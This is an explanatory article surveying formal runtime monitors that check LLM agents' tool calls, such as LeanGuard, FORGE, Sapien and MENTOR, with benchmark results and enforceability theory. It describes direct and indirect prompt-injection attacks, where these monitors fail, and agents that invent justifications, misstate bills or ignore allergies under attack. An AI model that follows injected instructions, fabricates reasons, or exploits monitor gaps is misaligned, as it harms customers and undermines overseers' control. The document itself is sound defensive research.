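**PREVIOUS** is true if a condition held at the preceding relevant event. For example, a shop might require that the last event on an order was a read. When the agent makes a call on order 17, the most recent event overall is the read of order 18, which doesn't show whether order 17 meets the requirement. LeanGuard can restrict the operator to events on the same order, so the preceding event is then the read of order 17.

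**ONCE** is true if a matching event happened at any earlier point, as in the rule "the customer has signed in". Negating ONCE is useful for setting limits, such as "nobody has exchanged this order before".

**SINCE** is true if a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. For example, the shop could require that the agent has not changed the order since reading it, which is true in the history above. If the agent had changed the delivery address after step 2, the rule would block the refund until the agent read order 17 again.

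Each operator can also have a time limit, such as ten minutes. All three use only the monitor's own history, so if a colleague edits order 17 through another program, SINCE won't detect it. The fresh snapshot has to capture that change.

### The theorem

The code for these operators could easily contain a small mistake, such as counting the wrong event as the preceding one. To rule this out, Sankar and colleagues define the policy language's meaning a second time, independently of the code, in an existing Lean library for temporal logic. The library's operators look forward in time, so the researchers list the history from newest to oldest. Moving forward along the list then means going back in time, and ONCE, for example, becomes the standard operator "eventually".

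They then prove that, for every formula and every history, the code returns "true" exactly when the logical definition is satisfied. They extend the proof from single formulas to the whole admission rule, including its treatment of errors. The resulting theorem is:

> For every policy and every context *c*, if LeanGuard returns "allow", then *c* satisfies the logical meaning of the admission rule.

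Lean checks all of these proofs when someone builds the policy. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof.

If the observations faithfully reflect the real system and every call with consequences passes through the monitor, as assumed earlier, the theorem implies that the agent can't cause a change in the shop that the Lean policy denies. A snapshot can still go out of date before the tool runs, so the database also needs something like a conditional write.

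### Tests on customer service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard returning only a refusal, and once with LeanGuard returning a refusal, the failed rules and a hint.

Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. In 17 of these calls, a required earlier step was missing, and in 14 the policy did not allow the call in the current state. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not determine afterward whether a customer had consented.

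With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls. The design guarantees this because LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy allows, and the researchers counted violations using the same policy. The measure also favors LeanGuard over the two other guards. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of conversations without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, which checks each call and gives the agent feedback, and 2.6% with Progent, which applies symbolic limits on tools. Neither difference from the unguarded rate was statistically significant.

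Agents completed 72.7% of ordinary tasks without a guard, 68.9% with refusals alone, and 70.9% with refusals and feedback. Only the drop with refusals alone was statistically significant. With feedback, success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other domains. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop in retail.

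Feedback also reduced pointless repetition, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719. Agents more often met the missing condition so that the action was allowed (48 times instead of 34), but this was still only 9.1% of the actions LeanGuard had refused. Many of the others had no legitimate version because the agent was trying to repeat something already done or do something the policy ruled out.

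### Tests under attack

Sankar and colleagues tested attacks using *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a set of more than 50 simulated environments for checking whether attackers can misuse agents. They covered seven of its 14 domains. A direct prompt injection puts the malicious instruction in the request to the agent, while an indirect one puts it in material that the agent reads while working.

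LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Largely for the same reason, success on the benchmark's legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

In this experiment, a sensitive write needed a grant naming the exact operation and resource, as well as a fresh confirmation. Some writes also needed a second party to review their contents. The researchers gave the agents grants to read the customer's own records and public data, but issued no grants, reviews or confirmations for writes. A legitimate flight booking therefore failed just as a fraudulent transfer did, because neither had the required grant or confirmation.

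| Domain | Benign success: no guard | Benign success: LeanGuard | Direct attacks: no guard | Direct attacks: LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
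| Files and operating system | 22.2% | 3.0% | none tested | none tested |

The travel and finance results are little help in judging a usable deployment, because refusing every call would have produced much the same figures. Telecom is the best evidence that LeanGuard can stop attacks without blocking legitimate work. Most attacks there failed, and the agents could still do their normal tasks because those tasks rarely need writes. Nobody has yet shown how many attacks would succeed if the travel agent also had permission to make legitimate bookings.

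Sankar and colleagues traced 1,918 benign episodes that agents completed without a guard and failed with one. In 992 of them, LeanGuard first intervened by blocking a patient's registration, which left later medical steps with no patient to work on. In another 810, it first blocked a write for which nobody had issued authority or approval. Only 103 first ran into a missing resource, an unclear effect or a similar error, and in 13 LeanGuard never intervened. The result is only slightly weaker without the medical domain, with benign success falling from 60.2% to 24.3% and direct attack success from 59.9% to 2.5%.

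The percentages also leave out episodes that the benchmark could not score, often because the conversation grew too long for the model or the automated judge failed. These were about 14% of the guarded episodes and 10% of the unguarded ones.

#### Harm without a harmful call

Even with LeanGuard, 289 attacks succeeded. It allowed no state-changing calls in any of them, and no calls at all in 158. The harm was in what the agent told the user. Some agents misstated the amount of a bill, asked for passport details under a false pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis.

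A check on tool calls can do little about attacks that work through the agent's reply. Among customer service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged only on the reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the medical domain, the success rate of direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering an excessive test, dropped to zero. Attacks that made the agent ignore a patient's allergy still worked in 26.4% of cases, because the agent can do that harm in its reply without calling a tool.

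### Repairing a refused call

Sometimes a refused call needs only a different argument. If an account has spent $60 of a $100 budget, a call to spend another $70 is refused, but a call to spend $40 would be permitted. LeanGuard includes a search that tries up to 32 such edits and returns the first one it can prove acceptable. Unlike ordinary admission, this search constructs a proof for an individual call.

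Sankar and colleagues ran the search on the 1,613 policy refusals from the customer service tests. Only 252 of these came from argument values. The rest needed a different fix, such as an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most were simple, such as the 64 that sent a refund to the original payment method and the 18 that charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

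The search ran after the conversations ended, so the agents never received the repairs. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't show that repairs cause success, since an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing well in other respects.

A repair must also satisfy a written condition about which edits preserve the user's intent. The proof can show that a refund to the original card is permitted and meets that condition, but not that the customer, who may have cancelled the card, would want it. Sankar and colleagues would still put a repaired call through ordinary admission, where the usual confirmation requirement applies.

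### Checking the result as well as the call

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, use a different form of proof, based on the logic that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. They give each tool *t* a contract:

> {*P*} *t* {*Q*}

ToolGate keeps its own store of trusted facts. It tests a tool's precondition, *P*, against the store before running the tool, and adds the result to the store only if it satisfies the postcondition, *Q*.

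In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool's precondition is that the store contains a location. It does, so ToolGate runs the tool. The result gives a temperature of 72 and sunny skies but no humidity. The postcondition requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the result, marks the tool as failed, and tries a second weather tool. The second tool's result is complete, so ToolGate adds it to the store.

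This is sensible for lookups but would be dangerous for refunds. Suppose a payment tool sends $80 to the customer and returns a malformed receipt. ToolGate would discard the receipt, which protects its store from bad data but doesn't undo the payment. The store would still show nothing refunded, and ToolGate would then try the next suitable tool, which might send another $80.

The experiments suggest that much of ToolGate's benefit comes from protecting the record. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of tasks was 57.0% for the full system, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions, and 37.6% without either. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of attempted calls in this benchmark, and about two fifths of those rejections came after the tool had run.

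The preconditions are also weaker than LeanGuard's rules in two respects. As Liu and colleagues define it, a precondition depends only on the stored facts, and in their algorithm the model fills in the arguments after the precondition has passed. The limit on order 17 depends on the amount of the new refund, so a precondition of this form could not enforce it unless the amount was already in the store. (Their error analysis does credit precondition checks with catching invented argument values, so the implementation seems to check more than the definition.)

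Part of the initial store also comes from the user's request. Recording "New York" as the location a user asked about is harmless, but if a customer says the parcel arrived on Tuesday, recording that as a delivery fact would defeat the purpose of the refund check.

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that if every contract is sound, every state the system reaches is well formed. A contract is sound if the results it accepts leave the store consistent and correctly typed. LeanGuard's theorem is instead about whether a call satisfies a policy.

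### Deriving permission from recorded facts

A third approach treats permission as a conclusion that the monitor must derive. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, write their policies in Datalog, a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. In their main example, an agent may file a request with the US Food and Drug Administration only if someone above the user in the reporting chain has approved it. Two rules define that chain, however long it is:

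```
Supervises(a, b) :- Manages(a, b).
Supervises(a, c) :- Manages(a, b), Supervises(b, c).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first rule makes a direct manager a supervisor, and the second extends this upward one level at a time. The monitor, FORGE, applies the policy's rules to the recorded facts and allows a call if it can derive "allow" and cannot derive "deny". The steps that derive "allow" form a small proof about that call. The Datalog evaluation always finishes, and its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

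FORGE also records which events each event depended on. In a demonstration with a coding agent, the policy blocked `git push`, the command that publishes code, until a passing security scan had followed every edit, so a scan run before an edit would not count. The agent wrote a search feature with a serious vulnerability and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the push and returned an instruction to run the scanner, which found the flaw. The push went through only after a repair and new scans.

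Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. LeanGuard lowered retail success, but it was tested with different models and policies, so the contrast is weak evidence about Datalog versus Lean. Under attack, FORGE had a milder version of the same trade-off. On AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark, a policy that traced where each argument came from cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

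The details of a policy can matter more than the language it's written in. In FORGE's airline policy, a customer's confirmation counts wherever it appears in the relevant message history, and it isn't tied to a particular reservation. A "yes" to one change could therefore count as confirmation of another. LeanGuard's matching rule would prevent this. Datalog doesn't require the looser rule, and the retail policy carries confirmations forward more strictly.

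#### When a missing fact counts as false

The guarantee depends on a contract between the monitor and the software that supplies its facts. The contract has two conditions:

- **Soundness:** every relevant fact supplied to the monitor is true.
- **Sufficiency:** the software supplies every relevant fact that is true.

If both hold, the monitor can treat any missing fact as false. Palumbo and colleagues prove that its decision will then match the one it would make if it had all the relevant facts. This is because the supplied facts and the true facts agree on everything that could affect the decision.

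Sufficiency is a strong assumption. If the dispute lookup times out and supplies nothing, FORGE's logic treats the dispute as absent and could allow the refund. The missing result breaks the contract, so the theorem no longer applies, but the monitor may be unable to detect this. LeanGuard, by contrast, would refuse the refund because the lookup failed.

As with LedgerAgent, much depends on how the author words the rule. If "allow" required a record that a lookup succeeded and found no dispute, FORGE could not derive "allow" after a timeout.

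FORGE assumes that it has recorded events from instrumented software before anything else uses them. Its developers, Palumbo and colleagues, note that if the software starts several tasks at once and FORGE does not track their messages separately, the monitor may decide from an incomplete record.

The contract also permits facts that come from a language model. In another demonstration, a manager asks a personal assistant whether Alex is free, and the policy forbids replies that explain why Alex is busy. A language model checked the wording, rejecting a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and accepting a second that gave only times. This lets FORGE control some harmful text that a check on tool arguments would miss. But if the recorded fact is defined as "the model found a reason in this reply", the contract is satisfied and the theorem holds even if the model overlooks a reason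 and the reply tells the manager about a doctor's appointment.

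## Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong?

LeanGuard's theorem holds for every policy, including one that differs from what the shop wants. LeanGuard can therefore allow calls the shop would forbid if the rules are too loose, or refuse calls the shop would want if they are too tight.

On order 17, a single mistake in the preconditions can make the monitor allow a refund it should block, or block one it should allow. If someone leaves out the delivery rule while copying the refund policy, the monitor checks only the owner and the amounts, so it proves that the $80 refund is permitted while the parcel is still on the truck. If the writer instead keeps the delivery rule but adds a rule that the order must have had no earlier refund, a customer who has already received $20 for a damaged box can't get the $80. The shop only wanted to limit the total, and $20 + $80 is less than $120.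 Another lookup won't help, because the monitor already has all the evidence, and the order doesn't satisfy the extra rule.

| State of order 17 when the agent proposes $80 | What the shop wants | Delivery rule missing | Extra rule: no earlier refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, $0 refunded | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| In transit, $0 refunded | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse |
| Delivered, $20 refunded | Allow | Allow | **Refuse** |
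| Delivered, $60 refunded | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A quick trial on a delivered order with no earlier refunds would reveal neither mistake.

Let *P* be the set of states in which the shop wants the call to run, and *W* the set in which the written rules hold. The monitor checks that *K* lies inside *W*, but the shop cares whether *K* lies inside *P*. The rules are too loose if *W* contains states outside *P* and too tight if it leaves out states in *P*, and they can be both at once.

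Rules that are too tight are easier to notice than rules that are too loose, because customers complain, while a refund that should have been blocked goes through without an error message. But Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) warn in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that when rules block too much useful work, developers may turn them off entirely.

Sankar and colleagues corrected LeanGuard's rules by hand. Other systems automate more of the rule-writing, starting from the user's request, a written manual or evidence about the tools.

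### Rules written for a single request

A general-purpose assistant might be asked to "refund the person who sent me money last week" and later to summarize an inbox. A fixed policy that allows payments would let a malicious email trigger a theft during the summary, while one that forbids them would block the refund. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request before the agent starts. This model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email can't influence it.

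A list of permitted tools would still be too loose. If the agent may list transactions and send money, it may send any amount to anyone. The request doesn't name the recipient, so the policy has to refer to something the agent will read later. Sapien's policies do this with regular expressions, a notation for permitted sequences, extended with variables and conditions. The refund policy could look roughly like this:

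```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(sender_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(amount_last_week))
```

The dot means "then", and `@history` stores the result of the lookup. The two conditions are short Python functions that the model writes along with the policy. They accept only a sender and an amount found in the past week's transactions. The policy blocks any payment made before the lookup. It also blocks a second payment, because the sequence contains only one.

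Even this policy may be slightly too permissive. In the language Tiffany and colleagues define, each condition tests one argument, so if Alice sent $20 last week and Bob sent $500, a payment of $500 to Alice would satisfy both conditions. The request is also ambiguous if two people sent money, and Sapien allows every reading instead of asking the user which they meant.

#### The enforcer

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a map of the points in a task with the calls that lead from one to the next. The enforcer tracks where the agent is on this map and which results it has stored. Sometimes the agent's calls fit more than one position. Suppose the user wants an invoice from Acme forwarded and a question from Bob answered, and each job starts with an inbox search:

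1. The agent searches for "Bob". The enforcer can't tell which job this search is for, so it keeps both interpretations.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". Two interpretations remain, with the search results assigned to opposite jobs.
3. The agent forwards message 9. Only one interpretation has Acme's invoice among the results for the forwarding job, so the enforcer drops the other.
4. The agent replies to Bob, and the enforcer checks the reply against the remaining interpretation.

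The enforcer allows a call if at least one interpretation permits it. This resembles the weaker test over *K*, but here the uncertainty is about which part of the policy an earlier call served, not about facts in the outside world.

Some policies can't be complete at the start. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online list, Sapien first permits only fetching the list, then has the model write further rules from the list's contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence those rules. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to let the list determine the agent's tasks.

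#### Scoped judges

Simple code can't check whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For conditions like this, a policy can use a language model to answer a yes/no question, and the model sees only the texts being compared. Ordinary code still fixes the recipient and the number of emails. An attacker who fools the model could get a misleading summary sent to Alice, but couldn't redirect the email to another address.

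#### Results

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely and that every scoped judge answers "yes". They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of calls the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a tool list for each task | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
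| Toolathlon (longer tasks), 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy. The difference was 1 to 5 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. However, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set.

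Most of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of some text, and the test assumed that an attacker could always get such text past a judge. Others succeeded because the model wrote a looser rule than it could have. For example, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Loose rules like this accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo.

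Rules that were too tight often came from wrong guesses about data the model had not seen. For example, one policy expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called it "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, no allowed call followed 37 of the 54 refusals, often because there was no other way to make the required change.

Sapien enforces what the user asked for without checking whether they are entitled to it. If the customer for order 17 is the user and asks for an $80 refund, a policy that follows the request permits it whether or not the parcel has arrived. The shop's own rules have to come from somewhere else, such as its staff manual.

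### Rules translated from a manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a manual once and reuses the result for every task. In its example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Temporal logic, which describes the order of events, expresses the requirement to check the distance:

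> ¬booked(*x*, *y*) **W** checked_distance(*x*, *y*)

**W** means "weak until", so the agent may not make a booking from *x* to *y* until it has checked the distance for that route. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. The shop could similarly forbid refunds on an order until a lookup on that order has returned "delivered".

A second set of constraints limits the arguments of each call:

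> class = business → business_allowed

A solver, a program that finds values satisfying arithmetic and text conditions, can also suggest a correction. If the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.

#### The refinement loop

MENTOR uses three language model agents to translate the manual:

1. The translator writes formal constraints from the manual and the tool descriptions.
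2. The evaluator writes example runs and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. Ordinary code applies the constraints to the examples and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the constraints or contests a label. An orchestrator settles any remaining disputes by referring to the manual.

The loop stops when the constraints and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement is evidence that the translation is right but doesn't prove it. In their experiments, Claude Opus 5 ran the loop, so the translator and evaluator could easily share a misreading. Suppose the shop's manual allows refunds "once the order has gone out to the customer", meaning that it has arrived. If both take this to mean that the carrier has collected the parcel, every label will agree with the constraints, and the monitor will allow refunds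 for parcels still on the truck.

A translation can also leave out part of the manual. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a smaller model translate the τ²-bench retail policy into rules for a deterministic gate. Of the 40 violations that still got through the gate, 21 broke one of two requirements that the compiled rules didn't cover. One of those requirements limited which payment methods could receive a refund.

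#### The labeler

The constraints work on structured facts, but the user's request and some tool outputs are ordinary prose. MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, to convert them into such facts. The labeler might record a request as a trip from Toronto to Chicago, in business class, with no urgent reason. It then gives the distance tool's reply one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", or no label.

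Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason when the booking tool rejected business class and asked for one. MENTOR helped by relying on whether the labeler found a reason in the user's own request. A rule that only checked whether the call contained a reason would have accepted the invented one.

#### Results

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on MANTRA, a benchmark they also created. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five runs.

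| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every score rose, but the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

The model that writes the rules can make a large difference. As the agent, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of Operations tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, and on 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet. In retail, Sonnet's rules did no worse than Opus's.

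### Rules learned from evidence about tools

Writing preconditions for hundreds of tools is slow, and the tools keep changing. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to infer a contract for each tool, covering what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The model can draw on the tool's name, description, input and output format, documentation, and traces (records of earlier runs).

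Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 synthetic tools for which they knew the correct contracts. The table shows averages over several models. F1 penalizes both missing and extra entries, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evidence given to the model | Preconditions, F1 | Effects, F1 | Contracts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The same, plus input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
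| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

Traces helped where the documentation was vague. Several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed a particular event's identifier. Traces showed that the search supplied this identifier. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects, and got 77% of contracts exactly right.

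Babu and Iyer then used these contracts to show agents only the tool they needed next. Four models succeeded 98.0% of the time on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with mock tool results, compared with 99.0% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

The preconditions in this benchmark mostly cover the information a tool needs to work, so the near-perfect precondition scores don't mean that a model can learn a shop's refund policy this way. For example, a refund tool needs an order number and an amount. A contract listing only those two items could score perfectly and still allow a refund on a parcel in transit.

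Traces don't solve this, because they show what happened rather than what should be allowed. Babu and Iyer mostly used successful runs, which don't reveal which circumstances were necessary. If every refund in the shop's records went to someone who paid by card, a model might infer that card payment is required and block customers who used gift cards. If staff sometimes refunded parcels before delivery, it might leave out the delivery rule. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) warns that traditional methods for mining rules from program runs can turn buggy behavior into the expected rule. (Profiles learned from an agent's normal behavior carry the same risk.)

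Failed runs can reveal the conditions a tool enforces, but not those it leaves to the policy. The τ²-bench cancellation tool, for example, leaves conditions to the policy. Babu and Iyer recommend keeping the contracts open to human review, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

### A model's judgment inside a deterministic check

In all of these systems, a language model helps write the rules. In MENTOR and some Sapien policies, a model also decides at runtime whether certain facts hold. Either way, the result of a deterministic check depends on a model's judgment, which may be wrong.

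A mistake in a reusable rule stays the same from call to call. Someone can find it before the rule goes into use and correct it once. Sapien gives people little chance to do this, because each policy covers a single task and nobody has to review it.

A labeling mistake happens during the task, often on text nobody has seen before. Suppose the carrier returns the message "Driver called at 14:10, no answer, parcel back at depot", and the labeler marks order 17 as delivered. The monitor then bases a correct proof on a false fact, as it would after a driver's mistaken scan. The labeler might also treat the same message differently next time, like Google's model judge.

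The choice of labeler had a large effect in one of MENTOR's tests. On Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% to 7% with five open models used without further training. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68%. Without MENTOR, the agent succeeded in all five runs on 33% of tasks, so it did worse with bad labels than with no protection. In retail, the choice of labeler made little difference.

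Sapien limits the harm by using judges only to add restrictions to those enforced by code. But if a judge determines whether the order was delivered, a wrong "yes" can still allow the refund. The shop would do better to get a status code from the carrier and refuse the refund if there isn't one.

### Finding wrong rules before they run

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the gap in meaning between natural language and formal rules as an unsolved problem. Several kinds of check can still catch particular mistakes.

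Static checks look for rules that can't work. Yu and colleagues found that a model had turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Simple code can detect this by comparing the rule with the list of tools. When the researchers switched off all these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules didn't work. But a rule can pass every static check and still mean the wrong thing.

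**Replay** applies new rules to recorded conversations and counts the calls they would have blocked. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that did the opposite, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. On replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations, which made the mistake obvious.

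Smaller errors are harder to find this way. One airline rule blocked all changes to basic economy bookings, although the policy allowed passengers to change cabin. Replay did not flag the rule, because NOMOS flags a rule for a tool only if the rule blocks at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful conversations. Comparing the rules with a handwritten set did not reveal the error either, because the handwritten set contained the same error.

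The recordings can also mislead. Anand and colleagues found that another benchmark, SOP-Bench, didn't check the arguments of tool calls when scoring runs. When Qwen3 did its patient intake tasks without MENTOR, 68% of the runs scored as correct had registered patients with details that didn't match the earlier lookups.

A high number of refusals is also hard to interpret. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule medical policy and replayed an agent's ordinary tasks against it. The translated rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent used the basic tools and tried to change a record. The researchers attribute this to covering more of the policy than an earlier handwritten set, which implemented 23 of the 88 rules. But a rule forbidding every change would also have blocked all 89 runs, and they didn't test whether agents could still do their work.

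Replaying proper behavior can't reveal a missing rule, because nothing in the recordings would break it. Finding a missing rule requires tests of forbidden behavior. In one of Yu and colleagues' attack tests, a user asked for an email, but a hidden instruction made the agent create a calendar event. The gate allowed it because the rule checked only that the user had requested some kind of change.

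*ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based system for checking agents' tools, recommends testing the rules with independently written scenarios and with mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone breaks a rule to see whether any scenario fails. If the shop deletes its delivery rule and every scenario still passes, none of them covers a refund for an order that is still in transit.

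## Which rules can such a check enforce?

A shop can write down exactly what it wants and still have a rule that no check on individual calls can enforce. Take two rules about refunds:

1. Refunds on an order never come to more than the customer paid.
2. After every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation email.

A monitor can enforce the limit by refusing the call that would exceed it. It cannot enforce the email rule this way because no call breaks that rule. An agent breaks the rule by making the refund and then doing nothing, but at every moment it could still send the email.

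Assume for now that the monitor sees every action and its effect, so that *K* contains only the true state. (Hidden effects make some of this harder.)

### Safety properties

A run is the whole sequence of actions, which may go on forever. The refund limit is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the shop has refunded $140 on a $120 order, no later action can undo the violation. The email rule is a liveness property, which means that any finite sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

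Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor's decision can depend only on the steps taken so far in a single run. The monitor can't allow steps that break the rule, even if a later step would repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking that later step. The monitor must also reject any bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that fits these constraints is a safety property.

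Such a check can enforce ordinary access control, because a run breaks the rule at the moment of the unacceptable operation. It can also enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, since the monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It can't enforce a ban on leaking secrets, because whether a secret influenced the output depends on what the program would have done with a different secret, and that can't be determined from one run. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies there are none. Tether's file labels work this way, so Tether sometimes stops an agent that has leaked nothing.

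A shop can partly enforce the email rule by forbidding every other call until the agent has sent the email. In a similar example from Schneider, a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except provide the service. The monitor can enforce that, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

Adding a time limit doesn't solve the problem either. "The agent sends the email within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a run breaks it at a definite moment. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by terminating the agent, because the ten minutes will still pass without the email being sent. If the limit were ten calls, the monitor could prevent a violation by stopping the agent before the tenth. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a customer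 opening a payment dispute, and generalize the definition of safety to account for this distinction.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) describe the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require it to be sound, meaning that the actions visible to the outside world always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

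An edit automaton could enforce the email rule by reporting success when the agent calls the refund tool, but holding the refund back until the agent calls the email tool. It would then release both. If the agent never sends the email, no refund takes place. Databases similarly save a group of changes only once the whole group is complete.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release what it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The liveness rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the last one can obey this rule forever without ever having everything closed at once.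 A shop that required a separate confirmation email for every refund would have the same difficulty if its agent always started the next refund before confirming the previous one.

The bigger obstacle for agents is that a monitor can't block many actions while making it look as if they happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that the program expects a reply to. The monitor can't fake sending it, because the reply has to come from somebody who received it. Similarly, a payment tool might return a receipt number that the agent needs for its next call, and the monitor would have to make one up if it blocked the payment. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. For example, the monitor could suppress a refund that needs the customer's password, but it couldn't insert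 one.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what remains possible when actions are irreversible and the monitor has to decide on each one before it runs. The monitor, which Ray calls a gate, receives three inputs:

- the history of actions that have taken effect;
- the proposed action, including data such as the recipient and amount;
- answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions, which could include whether the carrier has delivered the parcel.

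The gate allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. It can't hold an action for later. A blocked action has no effect on the outside system and doesn't enter the history.

Ray uses the same two requirements as Ligatti and colleagues. A sound gate never lets the rule be broken, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate changes nothing if all the agent's proposals comply. For any rule that at least one run satisfies, the result is:

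A gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether each finite sequence of actions is still acceptable.

A sequence is "acceptable" if no beginning of it irreparably violates the property. The program may use the answers to the yes/no questions. Ray also proves a narrower version for gates whose memory consists of a finite set of modes plus stored values and counters. These gates enforce exactly the safety properties whose acceptable sequences can be recognized using the same kind of memory.

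#### Why the theorem holds

One direction follows from constructing a gate that runs the deciding program alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would make the sequence unacceptable. The gate is sound because every run that breaks a safety property has an unacceptable beginning, and it is transparent because no compliant run has one.

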